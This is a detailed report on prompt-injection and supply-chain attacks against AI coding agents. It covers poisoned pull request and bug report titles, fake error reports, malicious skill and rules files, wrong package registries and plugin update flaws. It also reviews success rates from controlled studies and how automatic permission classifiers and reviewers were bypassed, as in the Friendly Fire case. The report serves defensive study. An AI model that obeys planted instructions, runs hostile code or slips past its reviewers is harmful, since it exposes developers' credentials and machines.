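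Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. According to SecurityWeek, researchers wrote a pull request title that led the agent to run commands, find credentials and publish them as if they were a security finding. They also used a misleading bug report title and follow-up comments to get a full API key from Gemini CLI Action. Neither attack required anyone at the project to do anything.

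The Copilot attack did need a user's help. According to ThreatCluster, the researchers hid their instructions in a part of the bug report that GitHub doesn't display, and somebody then had to assign the report to Copilot. This is a very small step, and careful reading wouldn't prevent it, since the person sees only a normal bug report. GitHub had added three further protections around the agent, including a network firewall, and Guan said he got past all of them.

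These were proofs of concept by researchers, and the published accounts report no theft from a live organisation. GitHub also limits the attack by normally withholding a project's secrets from jobs started by an outsider's pull request, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. A longer report on the same research, with the same title, adds that projects remain exposed if they use a setting that gives those jobs the secrets, and that attacks can also come through comments or existing collaborators.

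By Sharma's account, at least four of hackerbot-claw's seven targets had made the mistake of using that setting, including the well-known projects Trivy and awesome-go. The bot was looking for projects with weak settings, so its targets don't show how common the mistake is among projects in general.

All three vendors paid bounties for the findings, but bounties are evidently a poor guide to how serious a vendor thinks a flaw is. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, although it had paid $4,800 for the earlier report of the faulty permission check in its GitHub tool, a flaw it rated 7.8. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 after first calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce.

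The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the vendors fixed the flaws without issuing advisories or entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, so people running older versions had no warning. The lack of notice also makes past attacks harder to find, because a project that had lost a key would have had no reason to check its agent's logs.

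Anthropic's response does fit its general position on user consent, since an outsider could start this agent alone.

### Fake error reports

Public text can also reach an agent on a developer's own machine. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, named the attack "Agentjacking".

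Websites that use Sentry contain an intentionally public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* explains that anyone who copies this key can send Sentry their own reports. Tenet's researchers sent fake reports containing instructions that looked like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the error, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. Some agents did so despite instructions to ignore untrusted material.

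Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys it could have used in this way, and said that more than 100 agents acted on its fake error reports. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, these agents belonged to more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. The agents were at real organisations and seem to have been doing normal work, though TechSpective (2026) calls the study a controlled test.

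Tenet's result is the best evidence so far that agents outside a laboratory obey a stranger's text on a large scale. On the four-level scale, it counts as "obeyed" at more than 100 organisations, but not as "harmful", because the code was Tenet's own test code. The figures come only from Tenet, which launched a tool against the attack at the same time, so an independent check would be useful.

If all of those companies were among the 2,388, at least 4% of the exposed organisations had an agent that ran the code. An agent could act only if a developer happened to ask it about the fake error while Tenet was watching, so agents at the other 96% did not necessarily refuse, and the real share could be much higher.

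The user's only part in this attack is to ask the agent to fix an error, which is a normal use of the agent. The user doesn't choose to bring in the attacker's text and may never read it, so the delivery is direct even though a person starts the run. The attacker has to wait for someone to ask, which makes the timing less predictable than with an unattended agent. But the agent runs on a machine that probably holds far more than one project's keys.

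Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, six days before publishing, and Sentry added a filter for malicious content. A filter can block the wording Tenet used, but an attacker can try different wording. Sentry can't simply close the channel, because its customers need reports from the public.

### What the exposed agents had in common

Each of these attacks needed a place where outsiders could write, something that would make an agent read what they wrote, and credentials the agent could access or commands it could run.

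| Target | Outsider's text | What starts the agent | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Title of a bug report | A new bug report | Publishing tokens, through shared files |
| Datadog | Body of a bug report | A new bug report | No sensitive secrets |
| ambient-code | Rules file in a pull request | A pull request or comment | An access token, but only a few commands |
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | A new pull request | Its own API key |
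| Copilot Agent | Hidden text in a bug report | A person assigning the report | Keys and tokens |
| Agents using Sentry | Fake error report | A developer's request | Whatever the developer's account can open |

An open-source project can hardly stop accepting bug reports, and an agent that waits for a maintainer to start it saves less work. The last column is the easiest to change. Cline's agent only had to read and answer reports, which it could have done without running arbitrary commands. Cline has since removed the agent and says any replacement will be read-only. Hamsen and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to the files it needs and keeping secrets out of the step where it runs. They also advise treating the agent's output as untrusted, in case an injection gets through.

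Anthropic estimates that an attacker who gets 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once. If an agent answers every bug report, an attacker can make those attempts by filing reports.

It is much harder to say how many organisations are in this position. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public automated jobs that use Anthropic's Claude Code tool for GitHub. The count is a useful measure of these agents' popularity, but it includes jobs that only a project's own members can start and jobs with no secrets worth stealing, and it leaves out similar tools from Google and GitHub. According to SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise*, hackerbot-claw claimed to have scanned about 47,000 repositories. It attacked only a handful, but nobody knows how thoroughly it searched or why it stopped.

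Even if only 1% of those 10,000 jobs read strangers' text and could reach a publishing token, 100 jobs would be exposed. An attacker would need only one, in a project with as many users as Cline, to get a tampered release onto thousands of machines.

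## Controlled tests of agents given poisoned material

An exposed agent endangers its project only if it acts on what a stranger sends. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving an agent poisoned material in an isolated environment and recording what it does. These tests start after the material has reached the agent, so they estimate only the last share in the earlier formula, the proportion of agents that obey.

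### The first measurements

In September 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published AIShellJack, a framework for testing what coding agents do with malicious rules files. They gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot 314 payloads covering 70 attack techniques, and between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. The vendors have since replaced the models, so these figures mainly show that in 2025 a poisoned rules file often worked once an agent had loaded it.

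In *Takedown*, published the same month, Lee and colleagues instead looked for individual flaws in eight agents and found 15 security issues. They executed commands through five agents and stole data through four. One working attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists, so an attack that works once in twenty attempts counts the same as one that works every time. The vendors classed some of these findings as intended behaviour.

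The 2026 studies report success rates under more varied conditions, which makes it possible to ask what raises or lowers them.

### What the developer asks for

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack the same and changed the user's request. They took 20 popular open-source projects, including React and Requests, and planted code in them that read a file and sent its contents to a stand-in for an attacker's server. They then gave the projects to Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with all approvals switched off.

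The agent had one of four tasks: prepare the project's environment, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. The researchers worded each task in four ways, combined it with each of three sets of skills and rules, and placed the payload either in a file or in a separate script that the file called. Testing every combination on 20 projects took 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 1,920 runs.

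The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the file's contents reached the server. They separately counted alerts, meaning runs in which the agent flagged the planted code, warned the user or refused to run it. A language model identified the alerts, and its labels closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 192 runs.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
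| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The attack worked more than five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. An agent fixing a bug works on selected files and may never run the poisoned one. The agent hardly ever raised an alert, so the lower rate for bug fixing doesn't show that it was careful.

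The difference between running tests and preparing the environment needs another explanation. In the runs without added skills or rules, the agent read the poisoned file in 72% of test runs and 86% of environment runs, so it usually had a chance to notice the payload in both. But when it read the file, it raised an alert in only 11% of test runs, compared with 36% of environment runs.

Zhu and colleagues think the task affects how the agent interprets the file. When they asked it to prepare the environment for axios, a popular JavaScript library, it checked the configuration file, noticed a suspicious command that would run before installation, and warned the user. But when asked to run the library's tests, it treated the poisoned test file as part of the test setup and kept fixing and rerunning the tests.

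This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model was suspicious of the payload's location, whatever the task. The payload was in a configuration file for the environment task and in a test file for the others, and installation commands are a well-known hiding place for malware. Separating the two explanations would require putting the same payload in the same file and changing only the request.

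The agent didn't need to read the poisoned file to leak data. The published percentages imply that it never opened the file in 44 of the 159 test runs without added skills or rules, and that 12 of those 44 still leaked the data. The payload was ordinary code that ran with the rest of the tests, so a developer who ran them by hand would have leaked the same data. The study therefore measures how often an agent runs hostile code while doing its job, not how often it mistakes a stranger's instructions for the user's.

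The developer might also see nothing wrong. The agent completed the testing task in 68.7% of runs, but it leaked the file in about half of those. It completed the task without leaking the file in only 34.9% of all runs.

The wording of the request mattered less. The attack succeeded in 20.5% of runs with very short, vague requests and 25.8% with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues first suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and find the poisoned file, but later say that it makes the agent do less. The second explanation fits their data better. Vague requests didn't raise the alert rate overall. In their example, the vague request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52, and the agent never reached the payload.

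Vague requests are therefore a poor defence, since the agent also completed fewer tasks. The effect may be smaller than it looks. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), and the researchers chose the three alternative wordings because they had differed most from the standard one in a pilot on part of the same benchmark. Choosing them this way tends to exaggerate differences.

### Wrong names and wrong sources

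An attacker may not need to plant code in the project. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) changed only material such as the README and the list of required packages, so that an agent following the setup instructions would install the wrong thing. In June 2026 they tested twelve scenarios on nine combinations of a product (Claude Code, Copilot's command-line tool, Codex or Cursor) and a model. They asked each agent to read the project's files, install everything the project needed and check that it worked.

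They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing, because a package can run code during installation.

The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names, such as "tranformers" for "transformers", in 268 of 270 runs. Names that differed only in punctuation, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core", were harder to catch. Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, caught the error in all 30.

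More errors didn't necessarily make an agent more likely to notice them. When the researchers listed 377 misspelled packages in one file, Opus 4.8 caught the problem every time, but three of the other combinations never did.

The agents were much worse at spotting an untrustworthy source. A project can tell the installer to look for packages in registries besides the official one. In one scenario, the README pointed to an extra registry, running on the developer's own machine, that supplied a malicious package. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught this in all ten runs, but the other eight combinations caught it in only 7 of 80 runs.

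In the runs where Opus refused, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. An agent can't reject every extra registry, because many companies run private ones for good reasons. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models have read many warnings about misspelled packages but few about malicious registries.

They ran no comparison with human developers, so their results don't show that a person would have done better.

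One attack failed in all 90 runs, across all nine combinations. The program's error message recommended a package that wasn't in the project's list of requirements, and the agents refused to install it. These refusals don't show that agents distrust error messages in general, because the agents could check the suggestion against the project's own list. The result seems to conflict with Tenet's fake error reports and with 0DIN's demonstration, where Claude Code ran a command suggested by an error message. But in 0DIN's case the command belonged to the project, so a similar check would have supported it.

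### Warnings that come too late

Bagmar and Saraf also listed old versions of ten ordinary packages, each with a published security flaw. Every combination installed the old version in every run, 270 in total. Opus 4.8 named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot. The other seven combinations never mentioned it.

A late warning about an old version still helps, because the developer can upgrade before anyone exploits the flaw. It helps far less if the package stole the developer's keys during installation.

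Timing may also explain why security rules did so little to stop attacks in the repository experiment. Zhu and colleagues compared runs with no added instructions, with ordinary productivity skills, and with such skills plus security rules, for example a ban on running unverified code. The security rules raised the alert rate from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. The researchers say the agent often raised the alert during or after the attack. They propose that the software around the model stop the run as soon as the model raises an alert.

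The overall average hides differences between tasks, though. Averaging the published results for the four wordings gives these rates:

| Task | Attack success, no added instructions | Attack success, skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45% | 43% |
| Prepare the environment | 30% | 19% |
| Add a feature | 12% | 16% |
| Fix a bug | 4% | 12% |

Security rules may have helped with preparing the environment, where the agent was already more likely to raise an alert. The increase for bug fixing probably has another cause, since ordinary skills without security rules also raised that rate, to about 10%. The skills may have led the agent to run more tests. Each percentage comes from about 160 runs, so chance could explain some of these changes, and the results do not show that security rules never prevent attacks.

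More specific instructions can have a larger effect. Bagmar and Saraf hid the address of a malicious registry in a requirements file and gave the project to Codex. Codex never caught the problem without a security instruction. It caught it in 33% of runs with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with a detailed rule about registries. None of these instructions helped with old package versions. But when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known flaws, it caught one such package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

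However, the user has to know which danger to mention. In another test, Sonnet installed a package from the malicious registry in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked it for a quick security review, it identified the problem all ten times, but it hadn't checked before installing.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program of about 400 lines that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code can run the installation command. Such a check has the advantage of not depending on the model to be careful. The program blocked ten of the eleven attacks they tried, but they acknowledge designing it for those attacks, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would block unfamiliar ones.

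### The same model in another product

The harness, the program around the model, can also change the outcome. Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 the same poisoned project in two products. The model caught the registry on the developer's machine in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot.

The result was the opposite for Sonnet 4.6 with a registry on the public internet. The model caught the attack in all ten runs with Copilot and in none with Claude Code, so neither product was safer against every attack.

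The researchers attribute Claude Code's results to its pause before running a command, and Copilot's to built-in instructions that emphasise security. The first explanation is doubtful because they ran Claude Code non-interactively, with nobody to approve anything. They changed the whole product each time, so they can show that the product mattered but not which feature made the difference.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap. With no added skills or rules, their attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex, but in only 7.7% with the same model in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%.

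The agents with low attack success rates may look safer in these comparisons than they are. The researchers list a task success rate of zero for Claude Code across its 610 usable runs. If this isn't a recording error, Claude Code may have avoided some attacks because it never got far enough to run the payload. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks than Codex. A fair comparison would count only runs where each agent completed its task.

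### Instructions in skills and rules files

Unlike the planted code and wrong package names, the attacks tested in two other studies from 2026 depend on getting a model to follow a stranger's instructions.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, started with 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. They had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required "preflight" check to run before any other work.

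The researchers put these files into small projects and asked two agents, Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) and Alibaba's open-source Qwen Code, to build a simple web app. The agents could run everything without approval, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

The researchers report that the attack succeeded in 95.5% or 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6% or 74.0% with Qwen Code, depending on which of two slightly different counting methods is used. It made little difference which of the six models had written the description.

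However, a run counted as a success even if the agent only said that it would run the command. A separate check found signs that the command had run in only one of 5,629 completed runs. Yang and colleagues blame the time limit and the restricted test environment, which they think cut the agents off. That could be right, but they also say that in preliminary runs two minutes was long enough for both agents to run the command or decline it. The high percentages are good evidence that the agents accepted the instruction, but not that nearly every machine would have been compromised. Most of these runs fall just short of the "obeyed" level.

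The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, and individually they would have put Qwen Code's rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. Gemini CLI usually announced that it would run the check, whereas Qwen Code often mentioned the check and then moved on, which left the judges more room to disagree. One researcher labelled a sample by hand, mostly runs on which the judges disagreed, and estimated the rate at about 71%. That supports the majority vote, though it depends on one person's reading.

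The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of all runs. In one of these, Qwen Code noticed that the preflight script would delete the entire file system, so it planned the web app without it. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the check or mentioned it without committing to run it. Attacks meant to send data out of the machine succeeded in 38.5% of runs with Qwen Code, compared with 95.5% with Gemini CLI.

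Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because attackers could use more elaborate disguises, but rates in normal use could also be lower. They asked the agents to review the available skills and execute "necessary steps non-interactively", and an agent with a narrower request might never open the malicious skill. The rates also apply only to developers who have installed a malicious skill, and such skills are rare in the registries.

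Rules files can have a less direct effect, by changing the code an agent writes. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent replace a well-known package with an attacker's imitation, such as "numpy_hl" for NumPy. The imitation would work like the original but also run hidden code.

The researchers used an automated search to find effective wording. A language model wrote several versions of the malicious text, tried them on a simulated coding agent, analysed why the weaker ones had failed and rewrote them, repeating the process for up to 20 rounds. The researchers then inserted the best version at the start of an ordinary rules file.

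In the main experiment, the open-source agent OpenHands used this file while working on programming tasks that normally need one of five popular packages. It ran with confirmations off and with five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The harmless imitation packages only printed a message. They were on a local copy of the public registry, so the agent still had to install them itself.

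On average, the agent imported the imitation in 79% of tasks. In 68%, the finished code also ran and triggered the message, which is closer to real harm. That rate ranged from 10% for SciPy with the smallest model to 98% for pandas with Google's Gemma 4.

For imports, Wang and colleagues' search clearly did better than the strongest alternative, but by less than twofold. That alternative, an older automated method, averaged about 45% across the same combinations of package and model. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their search did more than five times as well as a hand-written attack, which averaged only 15%.

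The main tests also gave the attacker an advantage, because the researchers tuned the text on the same product and model they then attacked. A real attacker who publishes a rules file doesn't know who will use it. But Wang and colleagues report that the text transfers well between agents, and their wider tests included Claude Code and Cursor.

It is surprising that the agents imported "numpy_hl", since the agents in the setup tests nearly always corrected a misspelled name. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the gap. A rules file can also give the agent a reason to use an unfamiliar name, because a name that would look like a mistake in a README can look like company policy there.

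### Comparing the results

These studies use the word "success" for quite different events:

| Study | What counted as a successful attack | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A file's contents reached the attacker's server | 9% to 46%, depending on the task |
| Bagmar and Saraf | The agent went ahead without catching the attack first | 0% to 100%, depending on the scenario, product and model |
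| Yang and colleagues | The agent said it would run the command, or that it had | 72% to 96%, depending on the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's code imported the imitation package | 79% on average |

Gemini CLI's 96% and Codex's 46% can't show which product is safer, because an attack on Codex counted only if the agent sent data to a server, while Gemini CLI only had to announce its intention. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, as long as the agents did similar amounts of work.

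The experimenters also chose the payloads. Zhu and colleagues used a simple, publicly documented command, which a criminal might disguise better. Wang and colleagues put a lot of computing effort into their wording, which many criminals might not do. A test can therefore give a rate that is too low for a skilled attacker and too high for a typical one.

Zhu and colleagues note that they didn't test permission settings that make an agent wait for a person's approval. How much approval would help depends on what the person sees. In the skill-file attack, the approval request could show the harmful command, and an attentive developer might reject it. With poisoned tests, the developer would see a command to run the tests, which is what they asked for. An installation command that reads a hidden registry address from a file would look equally normal.

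Bagmar and Saraf warn that companies update their hosted models without changing the names, so the June results may already be out of date. A pattern that holds across versions is more useful than any one percentage. For instance, running tests was the riskiest task for Codex with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5, at 45% and 42%.

### Why 50% in a test is not a 50% chance of attack

A 50% success rate means that an attack works half the time when an agent is working with poisoned material. A developer's actual risk also depends on how often their agent works with such material.

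As an invented example, suppose a developer asks an agent to run the tests of 100 unfamiliar projects a year. One project in 10,000 is poisoned, and the agent runs the payload in half of those. The chance of compromise is then 0.005% per project (1/10,000 × 0.5), and the chance of at least one compromise over the year is about 0.5% (1 − 0.99995^100).

If one project in 100 is poisoned instead, the chance for each project is 0.5%, and the chance over the year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A laboratory test would still give 50%, because the agent is as vulnerable as before. Only the share of poisoned projects among those the developer opens has changed, and none of these experiments measured that share.

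A safer agent would still reduce the risk. If the success rate fell from 50% to 5%, the developer's chance of compromise would fall from 0.5% to 0.05% in the first case and from 39% to about 5% in the second. At the 50% rate, a company with 1,000 such developers could expect about five of them to have a machine compromised each year, even in the first case.

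## How more autonomous agents take over the user's part

How often an agent works with poisoned material depends partly on who chooses the material. The argument that the need for a user's help limits these attacks relies on a person finding a project, fetching it, trusting it, approving the agent's commands and watching the run. Coding products now do some of this for the user, so the protection may weaken over time. There is good evidence that people are doing less, but it is much less certain that attacks will succeed more often as a result.

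### Finding and fetching material

When a developer asks for a new feature without saying which packages to use, the agent picks them. Tencent (2026) calls the resulting risk "ghost dependencies" and says it is pervasive in real coding work. An attacker could study which packages a particular model tends to choose for a particular job, then poison one of them or exploit a known flaw in it, without any developer having to choose the package. The size of the risk is unclear, because "pervasive" isn't a measurement and Tencent also offers a tool against the problem.

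Agents can also find an outsider's text in places that seem internal. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) mentions an attack through a firewall's log. The firewall blocks the attacker's traffic but records it. An agent later reads the text when someone asks it to review the blocked traffic.

Fetching has changed most with plugins, which are add-ons for a coding agent. Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in which Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check that the plugin they installed was the version reviewers had approved. A background update could therefore install malicious code without any action by the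 user.

AIR calls this a "zero-click" flaw. The user still had to install the plugin, but might have chosen it carefully while it was still harmless. The attacker also had to own the plugin's repository or take it over. Gaining users may not be the hard part, since a plugin that AIR built for an earlier test spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal. The title of AIR's *Plugin4Shell* includes the phrase "millions of agents affected", which presumably counts agents with the flaw, not victims.

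Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. As of September 21, Microsoft had not fixed it in Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix it in Gemini CLI, which it is retiring (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). GitHub replied that its own platform already blocks the attack, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts (IlSoftware.it, *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*).

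For now, a person usually still decides to install a plugin or try a new project, even if an agent does the downloading.

### Trusting the project

The trust prompt has become less informative in at least one product. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that a project could run code through MCP servers, and let the user trust the folder with those servers off. Anthropic removed that option, and in its TrustFall research Adversa AI calls the removal a regression. All four tools Adversa tested ask the user to trust the folder and default to "yes". Help Net Security notes that only Gemini CLI lists the servers by name.

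TrustFall worked on build servers without even a keypress, because Claude Code shows no trust prompt there. Companies can block the risky project settings centrally, and individual developers can't override the block. Adversa's Alex Polyakov said his team had rarely seen a company configure this securely.

Datadog Security Labs showed in August that one "yes" could also let a project's code run before the developer had typed anything. GitSpawn, which Manifold Security disclosed on September 1, didn't need even that "yes", because in seven agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a project's own settings could run a program at start-up before any approval prompt appeared.

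However, GitSpawn is harder to deliver, because the harmful setting doesn't travel with a project when somebody clones it or fetches updates in the usual way. The victim has to receive the whole folder as files, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies often receive old client sites in this form, so they routinely open such folders. Most developers, though, get strangers' projects through a link.

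In the chat-group example, an ordinary poisoned repository compromised 13.5% of the group. A flaw like GitSpawn needs neither trust nor obedience, so it would compromise everyone who opened the folder in an affected agent. But it would compromise more of the group than the ordinary repository only if more than 13.5% were willing to open a folder that a stranger had sent as files. A fake recruiter could probably achieve that rate with job applicants, but a link posted in public couldn't.

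Four of the eight flaws behind GitSpawn were still unpatched two days after disclosure, according to Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026). Digital Matters later advised Claude Code users to install version 2.1.265 or newer, though one attack route in Claude Code was still open.

A flaw that Manifold had reported to Cursor in July was worse in one respect, because it worked with a cloned project and still took effect before the trust prompt. Cursor fixed the behaviour within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

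### A second model in place of the user's approval

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with manual approval "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Users could already skip all permission checks, but Anthropic considered this unsafe outside an isolated environment.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the developer can review those changes later through version control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it reasons through it before making a final decision.

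The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence its decision. If the agent tries to send a project's passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the upload without identifying the file that prompted it. A separate check scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent when it finds something suspicious.

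More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as sending internal data outside, weakening security settings or running code cloned from external repositories. One exception lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. Without it, the classifier would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. But a poisoned project can list a poisoned package, as in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, and the exception seems to cover that package too.

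When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code involves the user again after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the run is non-interactive, it ends instead.

OpenAI followed in April with auto-review for Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that lets it read files, edit the project folder and run local commands without network access. In manual mode, it must ask a person before going beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent now answers those requests, while the limits stay the same. The reviewer considers what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user must still give Codex permission to operate other applications on the computer.

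In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason as Anthropic, that frequent requests for approval often make long background sessions impossible. They illustrate the change with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The automatic reviewer instead approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

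Unlike the classifier in Claude Code, Codex's reviewer can read the results of the agent's tools. This helps the reviewer judge where an instruction came from, but also exposes it to any text an attacker has put in them. OpenAI warns that auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and that it does not check actions that stay within the sandbox.

### How carefully people approved commands

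Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that people had largely stopped checking permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. For comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't accept everything by habit.

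By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programming languages such as Python that allowed almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic also says that 62% of users had either turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines a drastic choice with one that could be trivial.

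Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company and not told what was being measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one normal permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

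The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files and passwords were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product does better than people. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

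Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the user enough information to decide. In July, the security company Wiz described a flaw called GhostApproval, in which coding tools' approval requests could hide which file the agent would change. Windsurf changed the file before the user could accept or reject the edit. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem and that there is no evidence of real attacks. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but it later changed how Claude Code handles such files.

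Of 100 dangerous commands that reached the approval step, people like Anthropic's testers would let through about 86, and auto mode about 11. Automating this step could therefore reduce successful attacks, at least when the commands look dangerous.

### What automatic review missed

Attackers will try to make their commands look harmless. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published a proof of concept called Friendly Fire. They asked Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with auto-review to check an open-source library for security problems. Disguised instructions in the library led both agents to run a malicious program without asking anyone. The attack used no project configuration and did not require the user to answer the trust prompt.

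Some of the models noticed that something was wrong. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. Khlaaf and Milanov say the attack worked repeatedly but give no success rate. They informed both companies, although neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of finding.

A test from the same month, commissioned by Anthropic, gave almost the opposite impression. The company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each, on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. Yet Sonnet 5 was one of the models that ran the malicious program in Friendly Fire, in a version of Claude Code released slightly earlier.

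The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks it had optimised against an older Claude model, and looked for harm such as data theft and fraud. Khlaaf and Milanov wanted to get one program past Claude Code, and they designed their disguise around the checks they had seen it perform. A score of zero against a fixed set of attacks poorly predicts what happens when an attacker keeps revising the attack.

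The Trajectory Labs test also can't show how much auto mode helped, because the Claude models hardly ever followed the hidden instructions even with permission checks off. Attacks then succeeded in 0.09% of runs on average, or about two in 2,160, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

The effect of automatic review is clearer for Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19% of runs with full access and 5.8% with auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories. This gap may exist because many of Trajectory Labs' attacks took place in a web browser, where the harmful action may not have required the reviewer's permission. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, so newer results could differ.

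Anthropic's tests of its classifier found gaps too. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The real cases didn't involve an attacker, so the 17% figure isn't an estimate of how many prompt injections get through. Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

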